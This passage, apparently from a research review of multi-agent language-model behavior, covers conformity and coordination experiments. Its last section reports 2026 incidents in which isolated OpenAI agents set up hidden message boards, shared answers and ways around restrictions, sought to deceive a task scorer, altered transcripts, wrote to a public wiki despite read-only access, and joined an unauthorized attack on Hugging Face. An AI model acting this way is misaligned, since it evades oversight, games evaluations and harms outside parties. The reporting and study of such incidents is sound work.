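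Copying spread revisions among agents and left the social populations with fewer lineages, but it did not produce longer chains of revisions. Skills in use at the end had gone through an average of 3.5 revisions in GPT-OSS's social populations and 3.7 in its solo populations. For GLM, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7. The loss of variety did not visibly lower accuracy within 49 rounds, but if only one lineage remains and its founding revision contains a mistake, every agent may inherit it.

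### Letting a simple rule decide

The models' decisions about copying seem to be a large part of the problem. Jha and colleagues also ran populations in which a rule decided each round whether an agent would revise its own skills or copy a particular peer. One rule was the social version of UCB from the bandit experiment, and the other chose at random. OpenEvolve then selected the skill with the best training score, as it did for a solo baseline.

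Both rules used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than this baseline, and their final accuracy stayed within about one point of it. At matched cost, the gains over the baseline were:

| Rule | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Social UCB | +0.79 ± 0.76 | +3.27 ± 1.77 |
| Random choice | +0.58 ± 0.90 | +1.56 ± 0.36 |

Only the result for GLM with random choice is statistically significant. It would remain so after correcting for these four comparisons, although the paper contains many other tests. It is the study's best evidence that copying skill files can be effective while using few resources, and it came from a rule that did not depend on who had the better skills.

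Choosing peers carefully may have mattered little because the peers were so similar. Under the UCB rule, copying spread the same few skills so quickly that the training scores of an agent's four peers typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. When the language models chose, they often picked the peers at the top of the list. The list was always in the same order, so Jha and colleagues can't tell whether the peers themselves or their position led the models to pick them.

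### How far the results reach

The experiments cover three fairly small models in the bandit task and two models on one benchmark. Jha and colleagues compared the populations at whatever number of tokens both had reached, not at a number fixed in advance. All agents in a population ran the same model, and only the most recently copied skill appeared in full when an agent made its decisions.

Some features of the set-up probably made copying less useful. All five agents learned from the same 100 training examples, so a copied skill saved an agent some searching but contained nothing learned from other data. Agents in everyday use see different tasks and may have more to teach one another, although a skill learned on another agent's task may fit less well. The populations were also small. A discovery takes the same amount of searching however many peers copy it, so more agents could benefit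 from it in a larger population, provided that enough of them keep searching.

### Systems built to share experience

Most systems that pool experience avoid Rogers's conflict of interest because the designer makes every agent contribute. In one prominent case, Jha and colleagues note, OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Other designers build a memory that agents write to after a task and read from before the next one. Researchers often report that such memories help, but they use different baselines.

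*XferAgent* (2026) lets agents of different kinds reuse written lessons from one another's tasks. It reports improvements over other memory-based methods and more successes as agents repeat tasks. The first result can show that one way of storing experience is better than another, but not that sharing is better than using the same number of tokens on private attempts. The second result also needs a control group, because agents given more attempts at a task usually solve it more often even without shared memory. The researchers kept the tasks that produced the lessons separate from the test tasks, but concede that the two may still overlap in meaning.

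*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes a common store of trajectories, the step-by-step records of what agents did. Producer agents add trajectories and consumer agents retrieve them, and an agent can do both. The stated goal is to improve the consumers' results, which is useful for someone who already has the records. A comparison at matched resources would also have to count what the producers used. G-Memory, described in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026), stores the experience of whole teams as general insights and condensed histories. A fair test of G-Memory would have to count the resources the team used on the earlier tasks that filled its memory.

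A reported gain from shared experience is hard to interpret without knowing who spent the tokens to produce that experience and how often agents reused it. Suppose, as an invented example, that producers spend 500,000 tokens filling a store, and that an agent with access to it needs 10,000 tokens per task instead of 15,000. The store cuts token use per task by a third, but over the first 50 tasks, agents with the store use 1,000,000 tokens, including those spent filling it, while agents without it use 750,000. The store breaks even at 100 tasks and saves tokens after that. If the producers were going to do their tasks anyway, keeping the records takes almost no extra tokens, and the store breaks even much sooner.

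Giving social and solo agents the same access to information matters as much as giving them the same budget. In another of Jha and colleagues' experiments, agents solved scheduling problems using procedures from a ready-made set of eight. Social agents did better when they could get better procedures from their peers while solo agents had to keep the one they started with. Most of that advantage disappeared when solo agents could also acquire any of the eight. A study that compares agents with a shared memory to agents with no memory has the same flaw as the first comparison, because it can't separate the benefit of learning from others from the benefit of having the information. A better control would give each solo agent a private memory and enough tokens to fill it.

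## When do groups of agents agree or divide work without being told to?

Groups of language models often settle on the same choice without being instructed to agree. They divide work less reliably, and in the experiment that examined this most closely, a hint to think about the other agents made a large difference. Joint behavior that no instruction specified is called emergent coordination, but researchers use "coordination" to mean three different things.

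Suppose five agents are writing a program together. If they all start naming variables in the same style, they agree. If one writes the tests while another writes the documentation, they have taken complementary roles. If they pursue a shared plan, each agent works towards a common goal and changes its work when another agent's part fails. Agreement and complementary roles don't require a shared plan. An agent can copy the most common style, and agents can end up in different roles by chance or because each reacts differently to the same event.

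### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia ran the best-known experiment on agreement in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026 under a slightly different title). They tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and each group contained copies of a single model. Half of the agents started with one option and half with the other. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it which option each of the others supported, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not ask them to agree.

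The models strongly preferred "yes" to "no", so De Marzo and colleagues used two meaningless options, the letters k and z, and swapped them at random during the run.

If $N_+$ of $N$ agents support the first option and $N_-$ support the second, the first option's lead is $m = (N_+ - N_-)/N$. The probability that an agent picks the first option was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\right]$$

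The number $\beta$ is the majority force. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ rises, the agent follows the majority more reliably. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

With a 60–40 split, $m$ is 0.2. If $\beta$ is 1.5, an agent picks the majority option with a probability of 65%. That is more than the 60% who already support it, so the lead tends to grow. If $\beta$ is below the threshold of 1, the lead tends to fade. At 0.8, for example, the probability is only 58%.

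De Marzo told ScienceAlert that every model they tested obeys this law, but the preprint reports an exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

### Why large groups stop agreeing

A majority force above 1 produces a lasting majority, but not necessarily unanimity. With $\beta = 1.5$, a large group settles at a split of about 93 to 7, where agents pick the majority option just often enough to maintain the split.

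For full agreement, stray choices have to be rare. In a unanimous group, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so if all $N$ agents choose once, about $N e^{-2\beta}$ of them will stray. This number is below one if

$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

which is the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues (2024) derive. It is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Above the threshold, the time a group needs to agree grows only with the logarithm of its size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large group will practically never agree.

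Larger groups need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakens as the group grows. A model's estimated group-size limit is the size at which the force required equals the force the model has.

| Model | Largest group expected to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000, the largest size tested |

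The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is rough, since De Marzo and colleagues timed only one run with 1,000 agents. They also report that the limit grows exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but that curve is based on a handful of models from 2023 and 2024. The limits aren't reliable estimates for current models.

The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares these limits with the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can keep up social relationships. The comparison is loose, because the agents had no relationships to maintain. They had only a list to go on, so the experiment shows what models do by default when they have no reason to prefer either option. The list called the other agents "your friends", but results were similar with "people" in the most advanced models. De Marzo told Dolan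 (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that majority-following is an ingredient of coordination but does not show whether agents can divide labor or reason about others' intentions.

### When the majority overrides a preference

Real choices are seldom between two meaningless letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine newer models and 100 pairs of opinions, from immigration policy to pizza versus pasta. To describe the results, they added a term $h$ for the model's own preference:

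$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta(m + h))\right]$$

Suppose that $\beta$ is 2 and that the model slightly prefers the first opinion, with $h = 0.2$. In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion 69% of the time, so the group moves towards it. But if only 10% of the group favors the first opinion at the start, an agent picks it just 8% of the time, and the group stays with the second opinion despite the model's preference. With a stronger preference of $h = 0.4$ and the same 10% start, an agent picks the first opinion 17% of the time, so support grows and the group moves to the opinion the model prefers.

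De Marzo and colleagues call the first outcome collective misalignment. For each value of $\beta$ above 1, it can last only if the preference is weaker than

$$h_c = \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

For $\beta = 2$, the limit is 0.27. A stronger majority force raises the limit, so models that follow majorities more closely can get stuck on a choice that goes against stronger preferences.

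In one test, 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When they started evenly split, they consistently converged on the first. When 90% started with the second, nearly all runs ended with the second. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the group chose renewable energy from every starting point. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the range where a Gemma group could get stuck on the less preferred opinion, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. Simulations that started with 95% of agents on the less preferred side mostly confirmed the boundary of this range. A temporary bloc of agents that never change their opinion can also switch a group to the other opinion, and the group may keep it after the bloc leaves.

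"Misalignment" is too strong a word for what the experiment measured. Here it means only that a group settled on the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start, whether the topic was pizza or public policy. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the preference $h$ from agents that were reading other agents' opinions, so it may differ from what the model would answer alone. They also switched off or minimized the models' reasoning, and the answers had no consequences. Their conclusion that testing models one at a time can miss group behavior is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that a group would carry out a harmful task that each member would refuse alone.

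Models can also follow a majority that is plainly wrong. Dolan describes another preprint by members of the same team, in which models judged which of two lines matched a third. They were always right when they answered alone, but made mistakes after reading that a group had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more when the prompt described the group as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

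### Small biases in large groups

Agents usually can't see what a whole population is doing. In Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, agents met in pairs and tried to choose the same word. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that whole groups came to share a word and favored some words even though individual agents did not.

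In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) examined how group size affects whether agents agree without being told to. Two agents drawn at random each picked one of two words, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The prompt told each agent to maximize its own score and didn't mention a wider group, so agents had a reason to match their current partner but no instruction to settle on one word as a group.

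To simulate large populations cheaply, Flint and colleagues recorded each model's word probabilities for every possible memory and then drew choices from these records. They checked the method against runs with the models themselves. They used four models and eleven pairs of words that differ in social meaning, and found three ways in which a group's choice departed from its members' initial preferences:

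- The group could amplify a preference that individual agents already had.
- It could develop a preference when individual agents had none.
- It could reverse the individual preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Reversal is possible because an agent's first choice and its later choices have different causes. Flint and colleagues measured the agent's individual preference before it had any memories. Its later choices depended on its recent encounters, and a model may switch to one word more readily than to the other after a failed match.

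Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" rose from 60% in groups of three to 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and practically 100% in groups of 1,000. In other cases, it took as few as two agents or as many as about 10,000 for the outcome to become certain. Tests with a few agents can therefore produce mixed outcomes even when a large deployment would almost always produce the same one.

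This seems to contradict the finding that large groups fail to agree, but the set-ups differ. De Marzo's agents read a list of everyone's choices and got nothing for agreeing, while Flint's met one partner at a time and earned points for a match. Even so, large groups of Llama agents failed to agree on two of the eleven word pairs. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, which they distinguish from misalignment with human values.

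### Groups that exchange reasons

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) let agents send short messages with a reason for their opinion. In most of the roughly 10,000 communities, 32 agents running the same model communicated for eight rounds. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise, and the program sorted its incoming messages into those from friendly contacts and those from unfriendly ones. The agents chose between two answers to mathematics problems or said whether they agreed with political statements.

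El and colleagues asked each agent for five votes per round and averaged them into an opinion $o_i$ between −1 and +1. They then calculated the group's net opinion and its conviction:

$$n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i o_i, \qquad c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i o_i^2$$

If half of the agents always vote yes and half always vote no, the net opinion is 0 and conviction is 1, which El and colleagues call polarization. If half vote yes three times out of five and the other half vote no three times out of five, the net opinion is still 0 but conviction is only 0.04, which they call indifference. Communities typically started out indifferent. Conviction rose with all four models in the main experiment, and more communities reached consensus as the rounds went on.

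In mathematics, the agents' majorities changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Exchanging messages therefore improved on the initial majority vote, which it did not do in most of the debate experiments. Part of the improvement may come from the extra computation spent on the messages. On political statements, majorities shifted from left to right more often than the reverse. These statements have no answer key, so the shift shows only that interaction can move a group in a consistent direction.

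El and colleagues fitted a formula of the same kind as De Marzo's, with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly contacts. It predicted agents' next opinions with an accuracy of 75% to 86%, on a scale where assuming no change scores 50%. When used to predict all eight rounds from the starting opinions alone, it scored 61% to 77%. Friendly contacts attracted agents more strongly than unfriendly ones repelled them, which favors consensus. In mathematics, agents with the correct answer had more influence than those with a wrong one.

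The formula did about as well on a mixed community of 32 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, predicting the next opinion with 80% to 82% accuracy. It therefore isn't limited to older models, although this test doesn't show how readily the newer ones agree. The formula can't fully predict what an individual group will do, because communities with identical personas, questions and connections often ended differently due to chance in sampling.

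### How much comes from shared training?

Copies of one model often give the same answer to a question without any contact, which someone who sees only the answers could mistake for coordination. Different models may also agree because they learned from much of the same text. Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that language models enter any group with knowledge and social expectations from training, so neither the individual model nor the interaction alone explains a group's behavior.

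The experiments differ in how well they separate these causes. De Marzo and colleagues' first study started groups evenly divided and swapped the letters at random, so a shared preference for the letter k cannot explain why everyone settled on the same option. But every copy also tends to follow the majority, and that tendency presumably comes from training too. The interaction determined which option the group settled on.

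Shared training could explain much more of the agreement on political opinions. When Gemma's copies moved from an even split to "gender self-identification", each may have given the opinion it would have given alone. A population stuck on the other opinion is better evidence of social influence, because the same model reached a different result from a different starting point.

El and colleagues tested a version of their formula that used an agent's persona and the question but no messages. It did no better than chance for three of the four models and scored about 60% for Gemma. This suggests that the agents' changes of opinion depended on their peers, although a better model of personal preferences might have predicted more of them.

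Flint and colleagues accept that individual biases may come from patterns in the training data and from later tuning, but argue that a group's bias also depends on how its agents respond to their memories. For example, all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his". Training also shapes how a model responds to its memories, so the sceptical reading is largely right about where the tendencies come from. However, knowing the members' first answers isn't enough to predict the group's choice.

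A study of agreement should include a control in which the same agents answer without seeing one another, because only agreement above the level in the control is evidence of coordination.

### Steering what a group learns

Agents can also agree because somebody controls the information they receive. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theory from economics in which people decide one after another and learn from those before them. In the paper's example, customers decide whether to go to a new restaurant. Each sees what earlier customers did and gets a private recommendation that is correct with probability $q$, called its precision. A planner, which may be a language model, sets the precision for each customer.

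Suppose the restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad and $q$ is 0.7. The first customer gets a positive recommendation and goes, so everyone now puts the chance that it is good at 70%. If the second also gets a positive recommendation and goes, the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.845$$

A third customer with a negative recommendation would still put the chance at 70% and go. From then on, every customer goes whatever their own recommendation, so others learn nothing new from their choices. Economists call this an information cascade, or herding. In this example, the cascade has a 15.5% chance of being wrong.

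A planner that wants customers to choose well can break the cascade by making the third recommendation more precise. At $q = 0.9$, a negative recommendation would lower the chance that the restaurant is good to 38%, and the customer would stay away. A planner that only wants to fill the restaurant can instead lower the second recommendation's precision to 0.6 after the first customer has gone. A negative recommendation then leaves the chance at about 61%, so the customer goes anyway. By holding the precision low, the planner can keep the cascade going after a single positive recommendation.

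The planner doesn't lie in either case. Arghal and colleagues also assume that it knows no more than the customers and that everyone can see how precise each recommendation is. They prove that even under these conditions, the planner can substantially improve or worsen the customers' decisions. In simulations with language models as both planner and customers, the planner's strategy broadly followed the theory but deviated in some important ways. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it deviated because the models did not update their beliefs as the theory's ideal reasoners do.

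Herding can look spontaneous to someone who sees only the agents' choices, when in fact a planner influenced it. A record of what each agent received, and who selected it, can reveal that influence. Even without a planner, the network connecting the agents affects what they learn because it determines what information reaches each one, as *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

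### Taking complementary roles

In some tasks, agents do worse when they all do the same thing. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which each agent guesses a whole number and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

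Suppose three agents must each guess a whole number so that their guesses add up to 50. If they all guess 17, the total is 51. If they all react by guessing 16, it is 48. Three identical guesses always add up to a multiple of three, so the group can reach 50 only if the agents make different guesses, for example if two stay at 17 and one moves to 16.

To detect such differences, Riedl measured how well the current guesses of two agents, $X_i$ and $X_j$, predict what both will do next, $T$. Mutual information, written $I$, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Riedl split it into four parts:

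$$I(X_i, X_j; T) = U_i + U_j + R + S$$

$U_i$ and $U_j$ are the information that only agent $i$ or only agent $j$ reveals. Redundancy, $R$, is what either agent reveals without the other. Synergy, $S$, is what can be learned only from both together. If two people each toss a fair coin and $T$ is whether the coins match, one coin alone gives no information about $T$ but both together determine it, so there is one bit of pure synergy. If the two coins were glued together and $T$ was the side they showed, either coin would determine $T$, and the bit would be redundant.

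A second measure takes how well the group's total error predicts its own next value and subtracts the sum of how well each agent's guess predicts that value. A positive result indicates synergy, but a negative one doesn't rule it out, because the sum counts redundant information more than once. A third measure tests whether the guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error better than those of the best pair among them.

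Such measures are often too high when there is little data, so Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled versions of the same games. One shuffle broke the link between guesses and particular agents. Another shifted the agents' sequences in time, which preserved each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others. A score that is no higher than in the shuffled data is not evidence of coordination.

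The main experiments used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under three conditions:

| Prompt | What Riedl found |
|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | Strong synergy over time, but little alignment between agents |
| Rules and a different persona for each agent | Stable differences between agents |
| Personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do | Stable differences that complemented one another and served the goal |

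Nobody told any agent which role to take, so the specific roles were emergent. But the personas already made the agents different, and the last prompt directed their attention to the rest of the group. The experiment shows that a general hint can lead to complementary roles, but it doesn't show that agents reliably find them without help. Riedl also did not test whether a group does better than a single agent.

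Rewards can lead agents to divide work without a hint. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money according to their contributions. The agents gradually specialized without a person assigning each role. The designers still set the rules of the market, so the division of work was less spontaneous than majority-following.

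### Does synergy show a shared plan?

Two simple programs could produce synergy in the guessing game if each lowered its guess after "too high" and raised it after "too low". Their next moves would depend on the total, which can't be worked out from either guess alone. An observer would therefore need both guesses to predict those moves, even though neither program represents the other.

Riedl used baselines without coordination to check for effects of this kind and reports that they do not explain the results. This strengthens the case that the agents' behavior was interdependent, but it doesn't show that they intended to help one another. Riedl does not claim human-like thought or a causal direction beyond the order of events. Under the plain prompt, the agents showed strong synergy but little alignment, which is a good reason to distinguish interdependence from an intention to help.

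Showing that agents share a plan would require a different kind of test. An experimenter could remove the agent that had been making the fine adjustments and see whether another takes over, or change one agent's goal and see whether the others respond. Agents that follow a majority or react to a common signal may pass one such test by accident. A shared plan would be the better explanation if the agents also wrote down the goal and each agent's part before acting, and departed from their usual habits to carry them out.

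## What happened when agents meant to be isolated found ways to share?

In at least two cases in 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found places to leave messages for one another and used them to exchange answers, tools and assignments. Neither case was an experiment, so there is no control group of agents working alone. But both show that agents can start learning from their peers without a designer arranging it. In the better documented case, the agents also divided work according to written plans.

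### A message board in a test of single agents

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and some ran for days. But they all used the same internal service for installing software, and some noticed traces of the others there and began to leave messages.

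OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the main message board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. The agent asked for ideas there on the evening of July 8. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

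### What the agents shared

About half of the messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could classify contained information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. The agents exchanged 5,161 files, including programs and notes. Some agents with the same task formed teams to work on it.

They also copied one another's ways of communicating. On July 9, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent set one up, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. This mailbox received replies, and a later agent wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the "new convention". In the final hours the investigators covered, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures to confirm who had written a message.

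The agents stuck on impossible tasks all wanted a way to pass them, and within hours they knew how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. Agents that arrived later picked up this belief from the board. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented it, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

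### How one agent came to assign work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The investigators call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the research. PHASEONE[big] wrote that the agents could form a broad coalition but were duplicating too much work. It divided the problem into several approaches and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents.

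While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be between 17% and 48%.

No person gave PHASEONE[big] this role. It had the founder's notes and more budget than most agents, and other agents may have treated its requests as instructions. But it did not control the group, since other agents sent about 90% of the assignments and different agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

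### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments could help the group only by putting the agent that ran them at risk. For example, agents wanted to know what the scorer did after a submission, but an agent stopped running once it submitted. Before submitting, it could arrange for the information to reach the board later, but it would risk failing its own task and gain nothing.

Several agents volunteered for such experiments. PHASEONE[big] also told others to recruit agents that had little budget left, and some recruiters pushed hard. One told a reluctant agent that it had no score left to lose and that its test could save hundreds of others. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance, but went ahead after its peers urged it to.

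The agents may have given up less through these decisions than it seems. Many volunteers believed they had already forfeited their score by seeing the correct flag too early, and the agent with the large budget wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero". The agent that had first proposed the experiments on the scorer prepared a riskier version itself, but withdrew minutes before submitting it, after weighing the risk to its own task against the likely benefit.

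The group also learned from a volunteer's failure. One agent tried to trigger a restart of its own computing environment and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

### Duplicated work and conflicts

Agents introduced rules to avoid interfering with one another. An agent could own a shared resource, ask others to hold off using it, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file without permission. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate.

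This comes close to the test for a shared plan, which is to remove one agent and see whether another takes over. The agents had written down the goal and who was responsible for what, and the teammate changed its own work to keep the plan going. A shared plan explains this better than agents reacting to a common signal.

But the rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint that one group's programs were blocking another's and that the first group had ignored requests to pause. Agents also raised false alarms and apologized for them. One announced that the environments restarted at regular intervals and told a team to prepare for the next restart, but others soon showed it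 was wrong.

### Why they joined the attack

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On July 11, one agent reported a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, and a second confirmed it. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. This resembles how agents follow the majority in experiments on agreement, but these agents also had a new reason to join, because the method seemed to work.

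Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons each had written down. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
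| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI puts more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass their tests, but Wijk and colleagues' account fits better with the fact that many agents already had the correct flags.

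The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One hesitated over running unauthorized code, then went ahead when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. Another asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a peer vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

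### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They analyzed 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They estimate that these cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. Agents had altered some of the transcripts.

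OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier sharing during training, how the behavior arose, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. The investigators could not query the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers affected some of their judgments during editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

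Three people could not read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that it made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated those agents were. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why individual agents acted as they did.

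The policy researcher Peter Wildeford said OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups such as METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access.

### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

On September 4, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report on a second message board. They had searched the public internet for traces of AI agents and found about 18,000 posts on DseWiki, a German site about programming that anyone can edit. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the site had only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

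Willison (2026) summarizes the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began posting links on the site on May 24, and a moderator removed some of them on June 2. From June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week and continued after a moderator began deleting pages. Activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst on July 1 and 2.

The researchers quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) think OpenAI had given the agents the task of looking up information on the web, where they were allowed to read pages but not to write anything. The agents used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. 24 Chasa's *„ОупънЕйАй“ призна за злоупотреби на нейни агенти с германски сайт* adds that the task had several rounds, with much less time after the first, and that some agents received questions others had already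 answered. If so, an agent could save time by reading an answer on the wiki instead of searching for it.

Before publication, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond to findings it had not reviewed. On September 5, it confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). OpenAI called the activity misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions, and later promised a framework for reporting such cases. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but did not say when.

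Much of the rest is inference.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI confirmed it. |
| They used the wiki to exchange messages | The posts are public, and OpenAI confirmed it. |
| They shared answers and ways around restrictions | The researchers read this in the posts. |
| They were working on a timed task in several rounds | The researchers inferred it from the posts. OpenAI did not comment. |
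| OpenAI staff noticed and stopped them in June | The researchers inferred it from visits to the wiki that they linked to OpenAI, shortly before activity fell. |
| The same kind of activity took place on other sites | Researchers and volunteers found similar posts, but could not trace most of the newly found sites to a company. |

The number of agents is also unknown. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 different names, but one agent could have used several names, and several agents could have shared one. It is unclear when OpenAI's leaders learned of the activity. Anonymous sources told Reuters that officials had known for weeks, while the visits to the wiki suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew more than two months before the report. Both may be true, since employees may have noticed the activity long before executives did.

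According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, the researchers had added ten more sites to their report by about September 10, and volunteers had traced likely activity to at least 14. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers believe the agents on the newly found sites were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face.

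### What produced the sharing?

Impossible tasks clearly contributed in July. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Each was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that a model had solved. But the wiki posts suggest that agents will share without impossible tasks, because agents there seem to have been answering questions that had answers. In both cases, agents needed something that another agent might already have.

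Training could have taught the agents to look for ways to share, since it sometimes rewarded them for getting around the intended limits of a task, according to OpenAI's technical report. In one of the training runs behind the July model, the rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The July agents also had unusually large budgets, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the message board.

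Sharing also needs a common channel. Agents had been leaving notes since May in the software service that later hosted the July board. OpenAI's repairs in early July erased those notes, and agents set up the new board within days. OpenAI notes that the July model had been in training while the earlier board existed. The erased messages may therefore have left a habit in the model's weights. Willison suggests that training could similarly have taught agents which wiki to visit, but nobody has confirmed this.

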